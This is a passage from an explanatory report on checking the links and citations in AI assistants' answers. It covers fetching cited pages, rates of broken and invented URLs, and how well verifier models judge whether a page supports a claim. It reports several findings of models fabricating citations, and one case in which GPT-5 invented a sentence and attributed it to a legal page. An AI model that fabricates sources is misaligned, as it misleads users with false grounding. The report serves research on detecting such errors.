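Citing afterwards had better coverage in all eight comparisons. Citing while writing had better correctness in six, though in three the gap was less than two percentage points. The trade-off is clearest on FEVER, where the advanced method that cites while writing cited correctly 94% of the time but included only 27% of the correct sources. Users of such a system would see few wrong links, but many statements would have no link.

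Human judges favoured citing after the answer is written. They found every claim supported in 78% of answers cited afterwards, compared with 69% of those cited during writing. They found invented or out-of-list citations in 37% of answers cited afterwards and 41% of those cited during writing. These averages include methods without retrieval, which partly explains why both error rates are so high.

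Speed depended more on the method than on whether citations were added during or after writing. On ALCE, the advanced method took about 17 seconds when it cited while writing and 6 when it cited afterwards. With simple retrieval, citing while writing was faster on three of the four datasets.

Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most, such as strict claim verification. The evidence is fairly weak, because the two advanced methods differ in much more than when they cite, and results from a model with 8 billion parameters may not apply well to the models people use now. On ALCE, the method that cited afterwards without retrieval scored 88% for correctness, more than twice the score of any method with retrieval. That is hard to explain given the study's conclusion that retrieval is the main source of good citations.

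The study also doesn't show whether operators need a check before delivery. Adding citations to a finished draft can leave unsupported claims in place, whereas a check is meant to find them. The coverage results suggest that a process designed to cite carefully as it writes may leave many sentences uncited, and a check that tests only cited sentences would skip them.

### Using both

The two approaches work well together. Kabra and colleagues say developers can combine EvidenT with systems that use a verifier, and VeriCite needs only one more test, on its final text.

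Pointers to exact passages would also make a check easier. The verifier could start with the quoted sentence and read the rest of the page only if that sentence doesn't support the claim. Even if it does, the verifier would need some of the surrounding text, because the next sentence may contain an exception. For example, a bereavement policy could offer reduced fares in one sentence and exclude requests made after travel in the next.

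An airline could use coded rules for refunds and fees, and a citation check for everything else its chatbot writes. It could also run that check each night on the rules and approved answers, comparing them with the live policy page. No customer is waiting for the result, so the check can be slow and thorough, and a person can review whatever it flags before the chatbot opens in the morning.

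## Can the checker read the whole cited page in time?

A nightly check of an airline's refund answers can take until morning, but software checking a live answer has a few seconds to open every cited page, extract its text and find the part that bears on the claim. If any of these steps fails, the verifier gets the wrong text or none.

### From a link to readable text

The checker sends a request to the web address, and the site's server replies with a three-digit status code. A 200 means success, and a 404 means the server has no page at that address. A 403 means the server has refused the checker access, and a 429 means the checker has sent too many requests. Codes from 500 up mean the server itself has failed. Codes in the 300s redirect the checker to another address.

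HTTP status codes are an imperfect guide to what a reader would see. Some sites return a 200 with a page that reads "not found", and others redirect every dead address to their homepage. A program that checks only the code will pass both. A page that returns a 403 to a program can still open for a reader, because many publishers block automated visitors but let people in. When Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, which retrieves pages for Claude, can't open a page, it reports the error inside a response whose own code is 200.

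A successful response may still not contain the article. Many sites send an almost empty page with a script that fills it in once it reaches the browser, and Anthropic's web fetch tool doesn't run such scripts. In a small test described in *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, the developer rhyannonjoy got only a title, a preview notice and a menu placeholder from a long programming tutorial. A verifier given this text would report that the page doesn't mention the claim, when in fact the article hadn't loaded. A headless browser, which runs scripts without displaying the page, usually solves this but takes longer than a plain request.

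PDFs need an extra step to extract their text. A scanned PDF has no text to extract, so the checker needs character recognition or a model that can read page images. Google's documentation for a similar Gemini fetching tool, *URL context*, lists PDFs as supported and YouTube videos as unsupported. But *Key Findings for Gemini's URL Context Tool, Gemini-interpreted*, another small test by rhyannonjoy, found that one public PDF failed in every run while a YouTube link worked. One file is weak evidence, but operators should test their fetching tools on the kinds of pages their assistant cites.

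### Links that lead nowhere

In early 2025, some AI search tools produced broken links most of the time. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The excerpts were easy to find with an ordinary Google search. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March, reported that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Grok 3's answers to 200 queries included 154 citations that led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's responses cited fabricated or broken addresses. The other six tools cited such addresses far less often. Few people use an AI assistant to identify a quotation, so these rates were probably worse than most users experienced even then.

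Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separated broken links by cause:

- A **non-resolving URL** returns an error code in the 400s or 500s, or no response at all. They left out 403s because these usually come from sites that block robots.
- A **stale URL** is a non-resolving URL with at least one saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. The page once existed.
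- A **hallucinated URL** is a non-resolving URL with no saved copy from any date, so it probably never existed.

Every URL that doesn't resolve is either stale or hallucinated. Knowing which it is helps with repair, because a stale URL's page may have moved or been archived, while a hallucinated URL has no page to recover.

They applied these definitions to reports that ten models had already written for DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English.

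| Model | URLs | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Stale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
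| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The paper's headline ranges, 3–13% hallucinated and 5–18% non-resolving, come from this table. Gemini's deep research agent had the highest rate in both ranges, which would otherwise end at 8.8% and 10.1%. Rao and colleagues also found more hallucinated links from deep research agents (10.7%) than from models with ordinary search (4.8%). But they tested only two agents, and Gemini's supplied almost three-quarters of the links. OpenAI's agent had a lower hallucination rate than six of the eight search models.

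They also ran three models with ordinary search on ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. The share of addresses that didn't resolve was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By field, it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and it reached 17.4% for Claude in healthcare. The software took these addresses from the search tools' records, which probably include pages that the model found but didn't cite, since GPT-5.1 averaged 46 addresses per question.

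Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, partly because they excluded the 403s. But gaps in the archive raise the rates, because the method counts a real page's address as hallucinated if the page has disappeared and the Wayback Machine never saved it.

### Having the model check its own links

The same team released a tool called urlhealth, 83 lines of Python code that an assistant can run on its own links. It works as follows:

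1. It requests the page's headers, the short technical summary that a server sends before the content. If necessary, it requests the full page.
2. If the code is 200, it labels the link live.
3. If the code is 404, it looks for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine. It labels the link dead if there is one and likely hallucinated if there isn't.
4. It labels everything else unknown.

Rao and colleagues gave the tool to three models and had them answer 435 of the ExpertQA questions. The models could test their links and replace bad ones over several rounds.

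| Model | Non-resolving without the tool | Non-resolving with the tool | Average rounds | Links labelled unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.5 | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 1.6 | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.1 | 20.2% |

The drop is large for all three models, though its exact size is uncertain. GPT-5.1's 16.0% is almost double its rate on the full question set, and the paper doesn't explain why.

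The tool also depends on the model acting on the result. In an earlier trial, the small model GPT-5 nano ran the checks but kept proposing the same bad links. It left 48 hallucinated links after up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were not live. An operator can avoid this by having ordinary software remove the bad links.

The experiment measured only whether links worked, so it doesn't show whether the replacement pages supported the claims. When replacing a dead link, a model could choose a working page that covers the right topic but doesn't contain the fact.

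Rao and colleagues opened 600 of the unknown links in a headless browser. Only 32% displayed the page, and 11% were dead. The other 57% led to a paywall, a robot check or a similar barrier on a working site, and they classified these as not dead. A citation checker can't read a page behind such a barrier, and the barrier doesn't prove that the page exists. A publisher's server may refuse a robot before looking up the address, in which case an invented article on that site would get the same 403 as a real one.

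### Newer figures

Most of the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from 171,264 conversations donated by 613 chatbot users. The researchers also sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to newer models. They sorted the cited links in much the same way, using the Wayback Machine for pages that returned a 404 or 410. The table covers cited links that had also appeared in the search results, which is nearly all of them.

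| | Cited links | Opened | Unverifiable | Hallucinated | Stale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Users' conversations* | | | | | |
| ChatGPT | 159,580 | 86.0% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude | 5,409 | 88.4% | 9.1% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Grok | 1,943 | 91.8% | 7.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek | 7,610 | 88.2% | 9.1% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| *Test prompts* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 526 | 87.5% | 11.8% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
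| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,790 | 89.3% | 7.9% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Grok-4.3 | 4,364 | 92.5% | 7.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Even these low hallucination rates may overstate how often the model invents links. The links came from a search tool, so the model is unlikely to have invented them. Many probably led to real pages that disappeared before anyone archived them, particularly since some of the ChatGPT conversations go back to 2023. Among the 8,930 links ChatGPT cited that were not in its search results, where invention is more plausible, the rate was 1.0%.

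Onweller and colleagues found only one failed link in 2,159 for GPT-5.4, so invented addresses now seem to be a fairly small problem in the leading assistants. Pages that exist but that a program can't read are several times more common.

### Blocks and paywalls

A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask specific programs not to fetch its pages. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 10.6% of the top million websites fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's main crawler, in August and September 2025. Only 6.5% blocked ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages in response to users' requests and is closer to what a citation check does. Popular sites block more often, and 25.2% of the top thousand blocked GPTBot.

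A robots.txt file is a request with no legal force, and *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites an experiment in which some categories of bot obeyed it more than others. An operator that obeys it will be unable to check some well-known sources directly, but may be able to read a copy elsewhere. The Tow Center found ChatGPT citing a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article, although *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler. However, a copy may keep an error that the newspaper later corrects in the original.

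Paywalls can keep a checker from reading many academic sources in full. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that helps peer reviewers check whether a manuscript's references support its claims. The tool looks for a free PDF of each reference in a series of scholarly databases and then on Google Scholar. It found the full text of 57.6% of 992 references from 23 papers. The rate was 86% in both computer science and physics, 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine.

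Of the 421 references the tool couldn't get, 231 had no free copy, 77 lacked an identifier such as a DOI, and 113 had a free copy that the tool missed. Better software could recover the last group, but most of the rest would require a subscription. Also, 7% of the files the tool downloaded were not the cited work.

Web search results are easier to open than academic references because search tools mostly return pages that a crawler has already fetched. A company checking its own chatbot has even easier access to the pages it needs. Air Canada, for example, could have read its bereavement policy directly from its own systems, without a paywall or robot check.

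### Pages that change

A page can change after the model reads it, so the checker and the user may each see a different version. In the AI Overviews audit, weather pages had new temperatures by the time the crawler reached them.

A second fetch may return the same copy of the page as the first. Google's tool checks the company's search index first and opens the live page only if the index has no copy, and Google warns that the content may be out of date. Anthropic's tool also keeps copies to save time. If the model and the checker both read yesterday's copy of a price list and a price has since changed, the claim passes but the user finds a different price.

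The operator has to choose between checking the saved text and checking the live page. Checking the saved text shows whether the model reported its source faithfully. It is also faster and works for pages that have since gone offline. For prices, policies and timetables, the live page is the better choice because it shows what the user will find, and people act on the current version. Encyclopedia articles rarely change enough for this to matter. Anthropic's tool returns the time of retrieval, which the assistant could display beside the link.

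### Long pages

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to Anthropic, an average web page of 10 kilobytes has about 2,500 tokens, a large documentation page 25,000 and a research paper in PDF 125,000. To limit cost and delay, many checkers read only the beginning of a page. The 5,000-character limit in Onweller and colleagues' relevance test would cover about half of the average 10-kilobyte page.

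A checker that reads only the beginning of a page may not reach the article. When rhyannonjoy set Anthropic's tool to stop at 5,000 tokens, the text ended partway through a link in the navigation menu, before the main text began. Removing menus and formatting first leaves much less to read. On another page in the same test, a plain-text version was around 60–65% shorter than the web version.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*, built a small verifier that marks each token of an answer as supported or hallucinated. It is an encoder, a type of language model that labels text instead of writing it. Encoder verifiers usually read about 8,000 tokens at once, but this one reads about 32,000. To make it use distant text, the researchers trained it to fill in missing words that it could recover only from a much earlier passage.

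The test used 337 answers about stories, articles and government reports with an average length of 17,500 tokens. Half of the answers contained false statements planted for the test.

| | 32K verifier | 8K verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents cut short | 0% | 95% |
| Hallucination recall | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Hallucination F1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Recall is the share of hallucinations the verifier caught. Reading the whole document helped a lot, but the 32K verifier still missed 45% of the hallucinations. Its recall and F1 imply a precision of about 0.46, so more than half of its flags were false alarms.

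The 8K verifier's recall of 0.06 is oddly low. Liu, He and colleagues attribute it to missing evidence, but hiding the evidence for a true statement should mostly cause false alarms, and this verifier instead missed almost all the false statements. Another possible explanation is that the software cut everything after 8K tokens. Because the input has the document first and the answer last, the verifier would then not have seen the answer at all in 95% of cases, and its recall would be close to 0.06. The paper doesn't specify where the cut fell, so the comparison may exaggerate how much a well-designed short-context verifier would miss.

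Although the model can hold 32K tokens, it struggled in a separate test to connect words more than 4,000 tokens apart, and was reliable up to about 2,000. On short documents, it did somewhat worse than an existing 8K verifier, with a token-level F1 of 0.53 compared with 0.62.

It is very fast, though. The researchers also tried early exit, which takes the verdict from a middle layer of the network and skips the later layers.

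| Document length | All 22 layers | Exit after layer 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 tokens | 2.1 ms | 1.5 ms |
| 8K tokens | 10.9 ms | – |
| 16K tokens | 32 ms | 24 ms |
| 24K tokens | 63 ms | 47 ms |

Stopping the model after layer 16 lowered F1 on the validation set from 95.5% to 92.8%. Stopping after layer 11 doubled the speed but lowered F1 to 81.2%, and stopping after layer 6 lowered it to 48.2%. For someone waiting for an answer, none of these speedups is worth the lost accuracy, because stopping after layer 16 saves 16 milliseconds on the longest documents. It could still reduce costs for an operator that checks millions of answers.

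### Finding the right passage

A large language model can read a longer page than this encoder, but it still has to find the relevant lines. Mocan and colleagues measured how often Ref Verifier returned the passage that human annotators had marked, counting up to three passages per claim. With GPT-5.6 Terra reading the full text, Ref Verifier returned the marked passage for 98% of claims when the text was an abstract and 68% when it was a complete paper. Each test had only about 65 claims, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

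An earlier design split each paper into short passages and ranked them by similarity to the claim. The right passage was in the top ten 75% of the time but in the top three only 52%. A second model that reranked the candidates raised the top-three figure to 69%, about the same as having the large model read everything.

A checker that misses the relevant passage can reach the wrong verdict. In a test on 100 citations, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the benchmark's verdict 73% of the time when it received the correct passages, and 64% when it received the three passages the tool found. If a checker reports that a long page doesn't mention a claim, it may have overlooked the sentence that does.

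### A delay budget for ten links

Ref Verifier took a median of 634 seconds, almost 11 minutes, to process a manuscript, which is fast enough for peer review but too slow for a chatbot. The median manuscript had 39 references and about 60 claims. Fetching the references usually took more than 65% of the processing time, because the databases limit how fast a program can query them and PDFs are slow to download.

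Suppose an answer has ten links to ordinary web pages, and splitting the draft into claims takes 1.5 seconds. Eight pages arrive in 0.6 seconds each, and one takes 2 seconds. The tenth never responds, so the checker stops waiting after 5 seconds. A small verifier takes about 0.03 seconds per page, and a large language model takes 2 seconds.

If the checker handles the pages one at a time, the times add up. Fetching takes 8 × 0.6 + 2 + 5 = 11.8 seconds. Splitting the draft adds 1.5 seconds and the large model's nine verdicts add 18, for a total of 31.3 seconds. If the checker fetches and judges all the pages in parallel, and splits the draft while they load, the user waits only for the slowest page.

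| Method | Small verifier | Large language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One page at a time, 5-second cutoff | 13.6 s | 31.3 s |
| In parallel, 5-second cutoff | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
| In parallel, 2.5-second cutoff | 2.5 s | 4.0 s |
| In parallel, using text saved from the search | 1.5 s | 3.5 s |

With parallel fetching and a 5-second cutoff, both verifiers finish before the dead page times out. An operator with this setup could therefore use the more accurate model without adding delay, though it would cost more.

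A slow page is also more likely than it might seem. In Rao and colleagues' ExpertQA data, about 20% of the distinct links were unknown, and 12% of those were connection errors, or roughly 2.4% of all distinct links. If errors occur independently, the chance of at least one connection error among ten links is 1 − 0.976¹⁰, or about 22%. Some connection errors come back immediately, but others use up the whole cutoff.

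Retrying adds to the delay. Onweller and colleagues allowed five retries with five-second pauses, which is sensible for an evaluation but could add 25 seconds to a live answer. A short cutoff with no retries reduces the wait but leaves more links unverified. Checking saved text is the fastest option, and it best suits customer-service chatbots because the operator can keep a current copy of every policy page.

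### Answers shown word by word

Most assistants stream their answers, so people start reading almost immediately. If the model takes 10 seconds to write the ten-link answer and the check takes another 5, a user who could have begun reading after a second has to wait 15 seconds.

The software can shorten the wait by fetching each page as soon as its link appears in the draft, or even when the search returns it, and checking the earlier claims while the model writes the later ones. When the draft is finished, only the last few claims remain, which might add 2 to 5 seconds. The total wait falls to between 12 and 15 seconds, but the screen stays blank while the model writes.

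The software could also release the answer one paragraph at a time. The user would see the first paragraph after a few seconds and could read it while the software checked the second. Single sentences are usually too small a unit, because a link at the end of a paragraph may cover everything before it. Some assistants already pause partway through an answer. With Anthropic's fetching tool, for example, the text stops while the tool retrieves a page.

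The safest way to catch an error like the one in the Air Canada case is to compare every claim with every linked page. Releasing paragraphs early weakens this check, because a page linked in the last paragraph may contradict the first paragraph after the user has already read it.

The assistant could also stream the whole answer and correct it a few seconds later. That would usually be soon enough for a person deciding whether to buy a plane ticket, if they notice the correction. Correcting the answer late is riskier when another program receives it, because that program may have booked the ticket before the correction arrives.

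## Can software tell whether a page supports a claim?

The verifier receives a claim and the text of the cited page, and decides whether the text supports the claim. Recent language models almost always detect a citation to the wrong source. They are much less reliable when the page is on the right topic but doesn't make the specific point. Some models also flag so many supported claims that an operator would struggle to use these models.

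### How verifiers reach a verdict

The simplest verifier scores a claim by the share of its words that also appear in the cited passage. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that this method would get wrong. A claim says the Taylor series, a tool from calculus, is a finite sum of terms, but it links to a textbook that defines the series as an infinite sum. If the textbook's wording were otherwise identical, 15 of the claim's 16 words would match, for a score of 94%.

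A verifier can also compare the meanings of the claim and the page. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. A similarity score measures how close the two lists are. This method can match paraphrases, such as "refund" and "money back", but it often gives a statement and its denial a high score too, because they are about the same thing. Similarity is therefore more useful for finding the relevant passage than for judging whether that passage supports the claim.

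An entailment classifier takes the page as a premise and the claim as a hypothesis. It estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. These outcomes correspond to supported, contradicted and unmentioned claims. The classifier used for ALCE only tests for entailment.

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes small models built only to check whether a document supports a claim, the best of which has 770 million parameters. The model reads one document and one claim and returns a score. A claim with several documents passes if any one of them supports it. The developers had GPT-4 write much of the training data. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination, then a document containing all the sentences. It also wrote versions with one sentence missing, which no longer support the claim. Training on both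 kinds teaches the model to look for every piece of the evidence.

HallOumi, from the AI developer Oumi, is about ten times larger, with 8 billion parameters. One version returns a verdict and a confidence score. According to Oumi, another also picks out the relevant sentences in the source and explains its verdict, which helps a person review it.

A general-purpose language model can check whether a page supports a claim by following written instructions. Leung and colleagues' prompt contains the claim and the page's address and text, and the model returns 1 for support or 0 for anything else, with its reasons. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has a more detailed prompt with separate labels for partial support, contradiction and insufficient material, which are more useful for repair than a single 0. Its prompt also requires the model to identify the passages behind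 its verdict and not to treat a page that failed to load as a contradiction.

### Setting the threshold

Turning a score into a verdict requires a threshold, which someone has to choose. By default, *MiniCheck* passes a claim that scores above 0.5. Raising the threshold catches more unsupported claims but also flags more supported ones by mistake. AIwire (2025) reported that HallOumi's confidence score is meant to let users make this trade-off themselves.

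The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose a score p is a reliable probability, so that pages support about 80% of the claims that score 0.8. Flagging a claim causes a false alarm with probability p, and passing it causes a miss with probability 1 − p. If a miss does M times as much harm as a false alarm, the operator should flag the claim when

p < M × (1 − p), which is the same as p < M / (M + 1)

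A threshold of 0.5 treats wrongly promising a refund and withholding a correct sentence as equally harmful. If the wrong promise is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 0.9. Raw scores are often not reliable probabilities, so an operator should test the threshold on its own answers first.

A language model that returns only a label has no threshold to adjust, but changing its instructions has a similar effect. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 tended to pass too many claims. Telling it to be stricter and check every detail barely improved accuracy, mostly because it then rejected more supported claims as well as more unsupported ones.

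Giving GPT-3.5 the user's question as well didn't help, because the model sometimes judged that the page didn't properly answer the question and so rejected a claim that the page supported.

### The early benchmarks

In 2023, Yue and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate at judging whether New Bing's citations supported its claims. New Bing also ran on GPT-4, so the model was in effect evaluating its own output, and Yue and colleagues warned against over-optimism.

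Li and colleagues then combined seven datasets into a benchmark with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. They reported macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two groups. After extra training on 13,000 examples, GPT-3.5 scored 77.7% on datasets like those it had trained on and 81.9% on others. GPT-4, without extra training, scored 73.3% and 78.9%. On ExpertQA's specialist questions, no model scored above 62%.

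A review of 321 of GPT-3.5's wrong verdicts found that the model had overlooked or misread a detail in 66% of them. One page described a man as apparently a Party leader who had fallen out of favour with the regime, and GPT-3.5 accepted it as support for the claim that he became a traitor. Another 27% arose because the human annotators had seen the whole web page, while the model had only an extract.

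The best small verifier in *MiniCheck* matched GPT-4's accuracy across ten datasets at 1/400 of the cost. The lower cost matters because even a short text can require many checks. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate facts, so comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

Oumi reports a macro-F1 of 77.2% for HallOumi, compared with 69.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 65.9% for OpenAI's o1-preview. This is the developer's own comparison, and the larger models in it are now old.

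### How often people agree

These scores treat human labels as correct, but people often disagree about support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) measured this at an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Human judges and GPT-4o read sentences from 45 systems' answers, each with the first passage it cited, and judged whether the passage gave it full, partial or no support. For 6,742 of these pairs, the human judges did not see GPT-4o's label.

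| Label | Human judges | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

The human judges and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of the pairs. In a second group of 4,165 pairs, the judges saw GPT-4o's label first, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase may have come from judges catching their own mistakes, and some from judges going along with the model.

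Another person then judged 537 of the disputed pairs from scratch. They agreed with GPT-4o on slightly more than half and with the original judge on about a third. Some of the original labels were careless. One judge found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. But GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing. One person's opinion isn't enough to show that GPT-4o is more accurate than the original judges.

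GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the competing systems in a similar order despite this disagreement. That is a reason to trust GPT-4o for audits, but a weaker reason to trust it for checking citations before delivery.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for wrong labels in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. They ran four large models and kept the examples where a model contradicted the human label and gave reasons that three automated judges accepted. The researchers then reviewed these 344 examples by hand. The original label was wrong in 117, the answer was debatable in 159, and the model was clearly mistaken in 68.

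Many of the debatable cases depended on what the reader already knew. A page about "United" supports a claim about the "Red Devils" only for someone who knows that "Red Devils" is Manchester United's nickname. Two strong models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85% of the clear examples but only 69% of the debatable ones.

Correcting the labels and removing the debatable examples moved a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck from second to fifth out of nine in the rankings. The method probably favours large models a little, because it could find a bad label only where a large model disagreed with that label. On the cleaned set, the best verifier was o1 with nine worked examples in its prompt, which scored 88.7% macro-F1, compared with 81.2% for MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues warn that the proportion of bad labels they found doesn't describe the original benchmarks, because the team had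 already filtered out many unclear claims.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) lets verifiers challenge the labels used to score them. A verifier that disagrees with a label has to submit evidence, and an auditor decides whether to change the label before scoring begins. The paper applies this method to research reports because developers had designed most verifiers for short, simple facts, and no benchmark tested whether they worked on longer reports.

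### False alarms in the 2026 tests

Leung and colleagues, who work at the accounting firm PwC, tested eight language models as verifiers. They started with a long report on 25 topics and altered about 60% of its claims. Some changes were simple, such as a wrong date, and others were subtler, such as swapping cause and effect. They then used Onweller and colleagues' software to pair each claim with its link, which gave 624 pairs. Six models proposed what the correct labels should be, and a person reviewed all the labels.

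The verifiers rejected about 86% of the most subtly altered claims and nearly all of the most obviously altered ones. Their main problem was that they also rejected supported claims, at rates ranging from 18% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for GPT-OSS-120B.

These rates come from only about 115 supported pairs, or 18.4% of the total. That share is far below the roughly 40% of claims that the researchers left unchanged, which suggests that many of the unchanged claims already had citations that didn't support them. Two of the eight verifiers had also helped propose the labels.

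The eight models' F1 scores for support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, close enough that the differences could be chance, although the most expensive model cost 49 times as much to run as the cheapest. Models with similar F1 scores can still make very different errors. Calculated from the published figures, GPT-5.4-mini's miss rate for unsupported pairs was about 14%, while GPT-OSS-120B's was only about 2%. F1 alone doesn't show that GPT-5.4-mini is lenient and GPT-OSS-120B is strict, so an operator choosing between them should compare how often each accepts unsupported pairs and how often it rejects supported ones.

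### Legal citations on the right topic but the wrong page

A harder test comes from American law, where lawyers often cite a case and a specific page. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, and changed some of them. Easy changes replaced the case with an unrelated one, medium changes replaced it with another case from the same document, and hard changes kept the case and altered only the page number.

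For the hard changes, the model received only the text of the cited page, so it didn't have to search a long document, but it still often accepted the wrong page. Verma then tried a page-grounded prompt with instructions to look for any quoted words on the page, not to treat a similar topic as support, and not to write that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. The prompt also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. The table shows results on court opinions for six of the 14 model configurations.

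| Model | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | False alarms | Wrong page caught, page-grounded | False alarms, page-grounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 44.3% | 7.7% | 62.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
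| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |

(Verma calls a false alarm a "false positive". Li and Leung use the same term for the opposite error, a miss.)

In one example, a brief quotes a court as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the altered citation leads to a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and invented a sentence that it attributed to the page. About two-thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined had a confident explanation of this kind, so a reviewer who read only the explanation could easily have agreed.

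When GPT-5 missed an error in a citation with a direct quotation, the quoted words were not on the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search, which takes almost no compute, would have caught most of those errors. The page-grounded prompt also helped with citations that had no quotation, raising the share of wrong pages GPT-5 caught by 10.5 percentage points.

Verma concludes that the new prompt makes models more sceptical overall without making them more selective. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarms tripled. It seems too harsh for Claude Opus 4.6, whose detection rate for wrong pages rose by 15 points while its false alarm rate rose by only one, though it still missed almost half of the wrong pages.

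The models did better on briefs, where they caught 52% to 83% of the wrong pages with the original prompt. The true rates may be a little higher on both kinds of document, because a neighbouring page sometimes supports the claim too. Three legal analysts agreed with the expected labels 84% to 88% of the time. Legal support can depend on analogy, so it should be easier to judge whether a refund policy or a timetable supports a claim.

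### A verifier stricter than people

*Does the Citation Matter?* (October 2026) shows how much a verifier's errors can change the result of an audit. The researchers sent 3,611 health questions to Google and got 3,474 usable AI Overviews, containing 24,060 statements. They used HallOumi to judge the 12,175 statements it could score against a linked page. Another 4,996 were factual statements with no link. Overviews with no links at all were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

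The software divided each page into overlapping windows of 1,600 tokens. A sentence passed if HallOumi gave at least a 0.50 probability of support for any window of any page linked to it. A statement, which could be a paragraph or a bullet point, passed if at least half of its factual sentences did. This rule is lenient because a statement with two factual sentences would pass even if one of them failed.

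HallOumi classified 47.1% of the statements as supported. One that failed came from an overview answering a parent's question about whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which wasn't on any of the linked pages.

Two people then judged 100 statements, each taking a different share. They found 67 supported, of which HallOumi had passed 51 (76.1%). They found 33 unsupported, of which HallOumi had flagged 30 (90.9%). In other words, HallOumi raised 16 false alarms and had three misses. The researchers used these rates to correct the overall figure:

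corrected support = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 / 0.670 = 56.7%

The correction subtracts the statements that HallOumi probably passed by mistake and adds back the larger number that it probably flagged by mistake. It relies on only 100 statements, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%. It also assumes that the two people's labels were right, though no second person checked them.

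Even the corrected figure is far worse than the 11% of claims that Xu and colleagues found unsupported. The health questions were longer and more complex, the verifiers were different, and this study accepted support only from pages linked to the statement, rather than from any page cited in the overview.

The correction doesn't identify which flagged statements had support, so it doesn't help in deciding, before delivery, whether to show a particular sentence.

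### The errors that are hardest to judge

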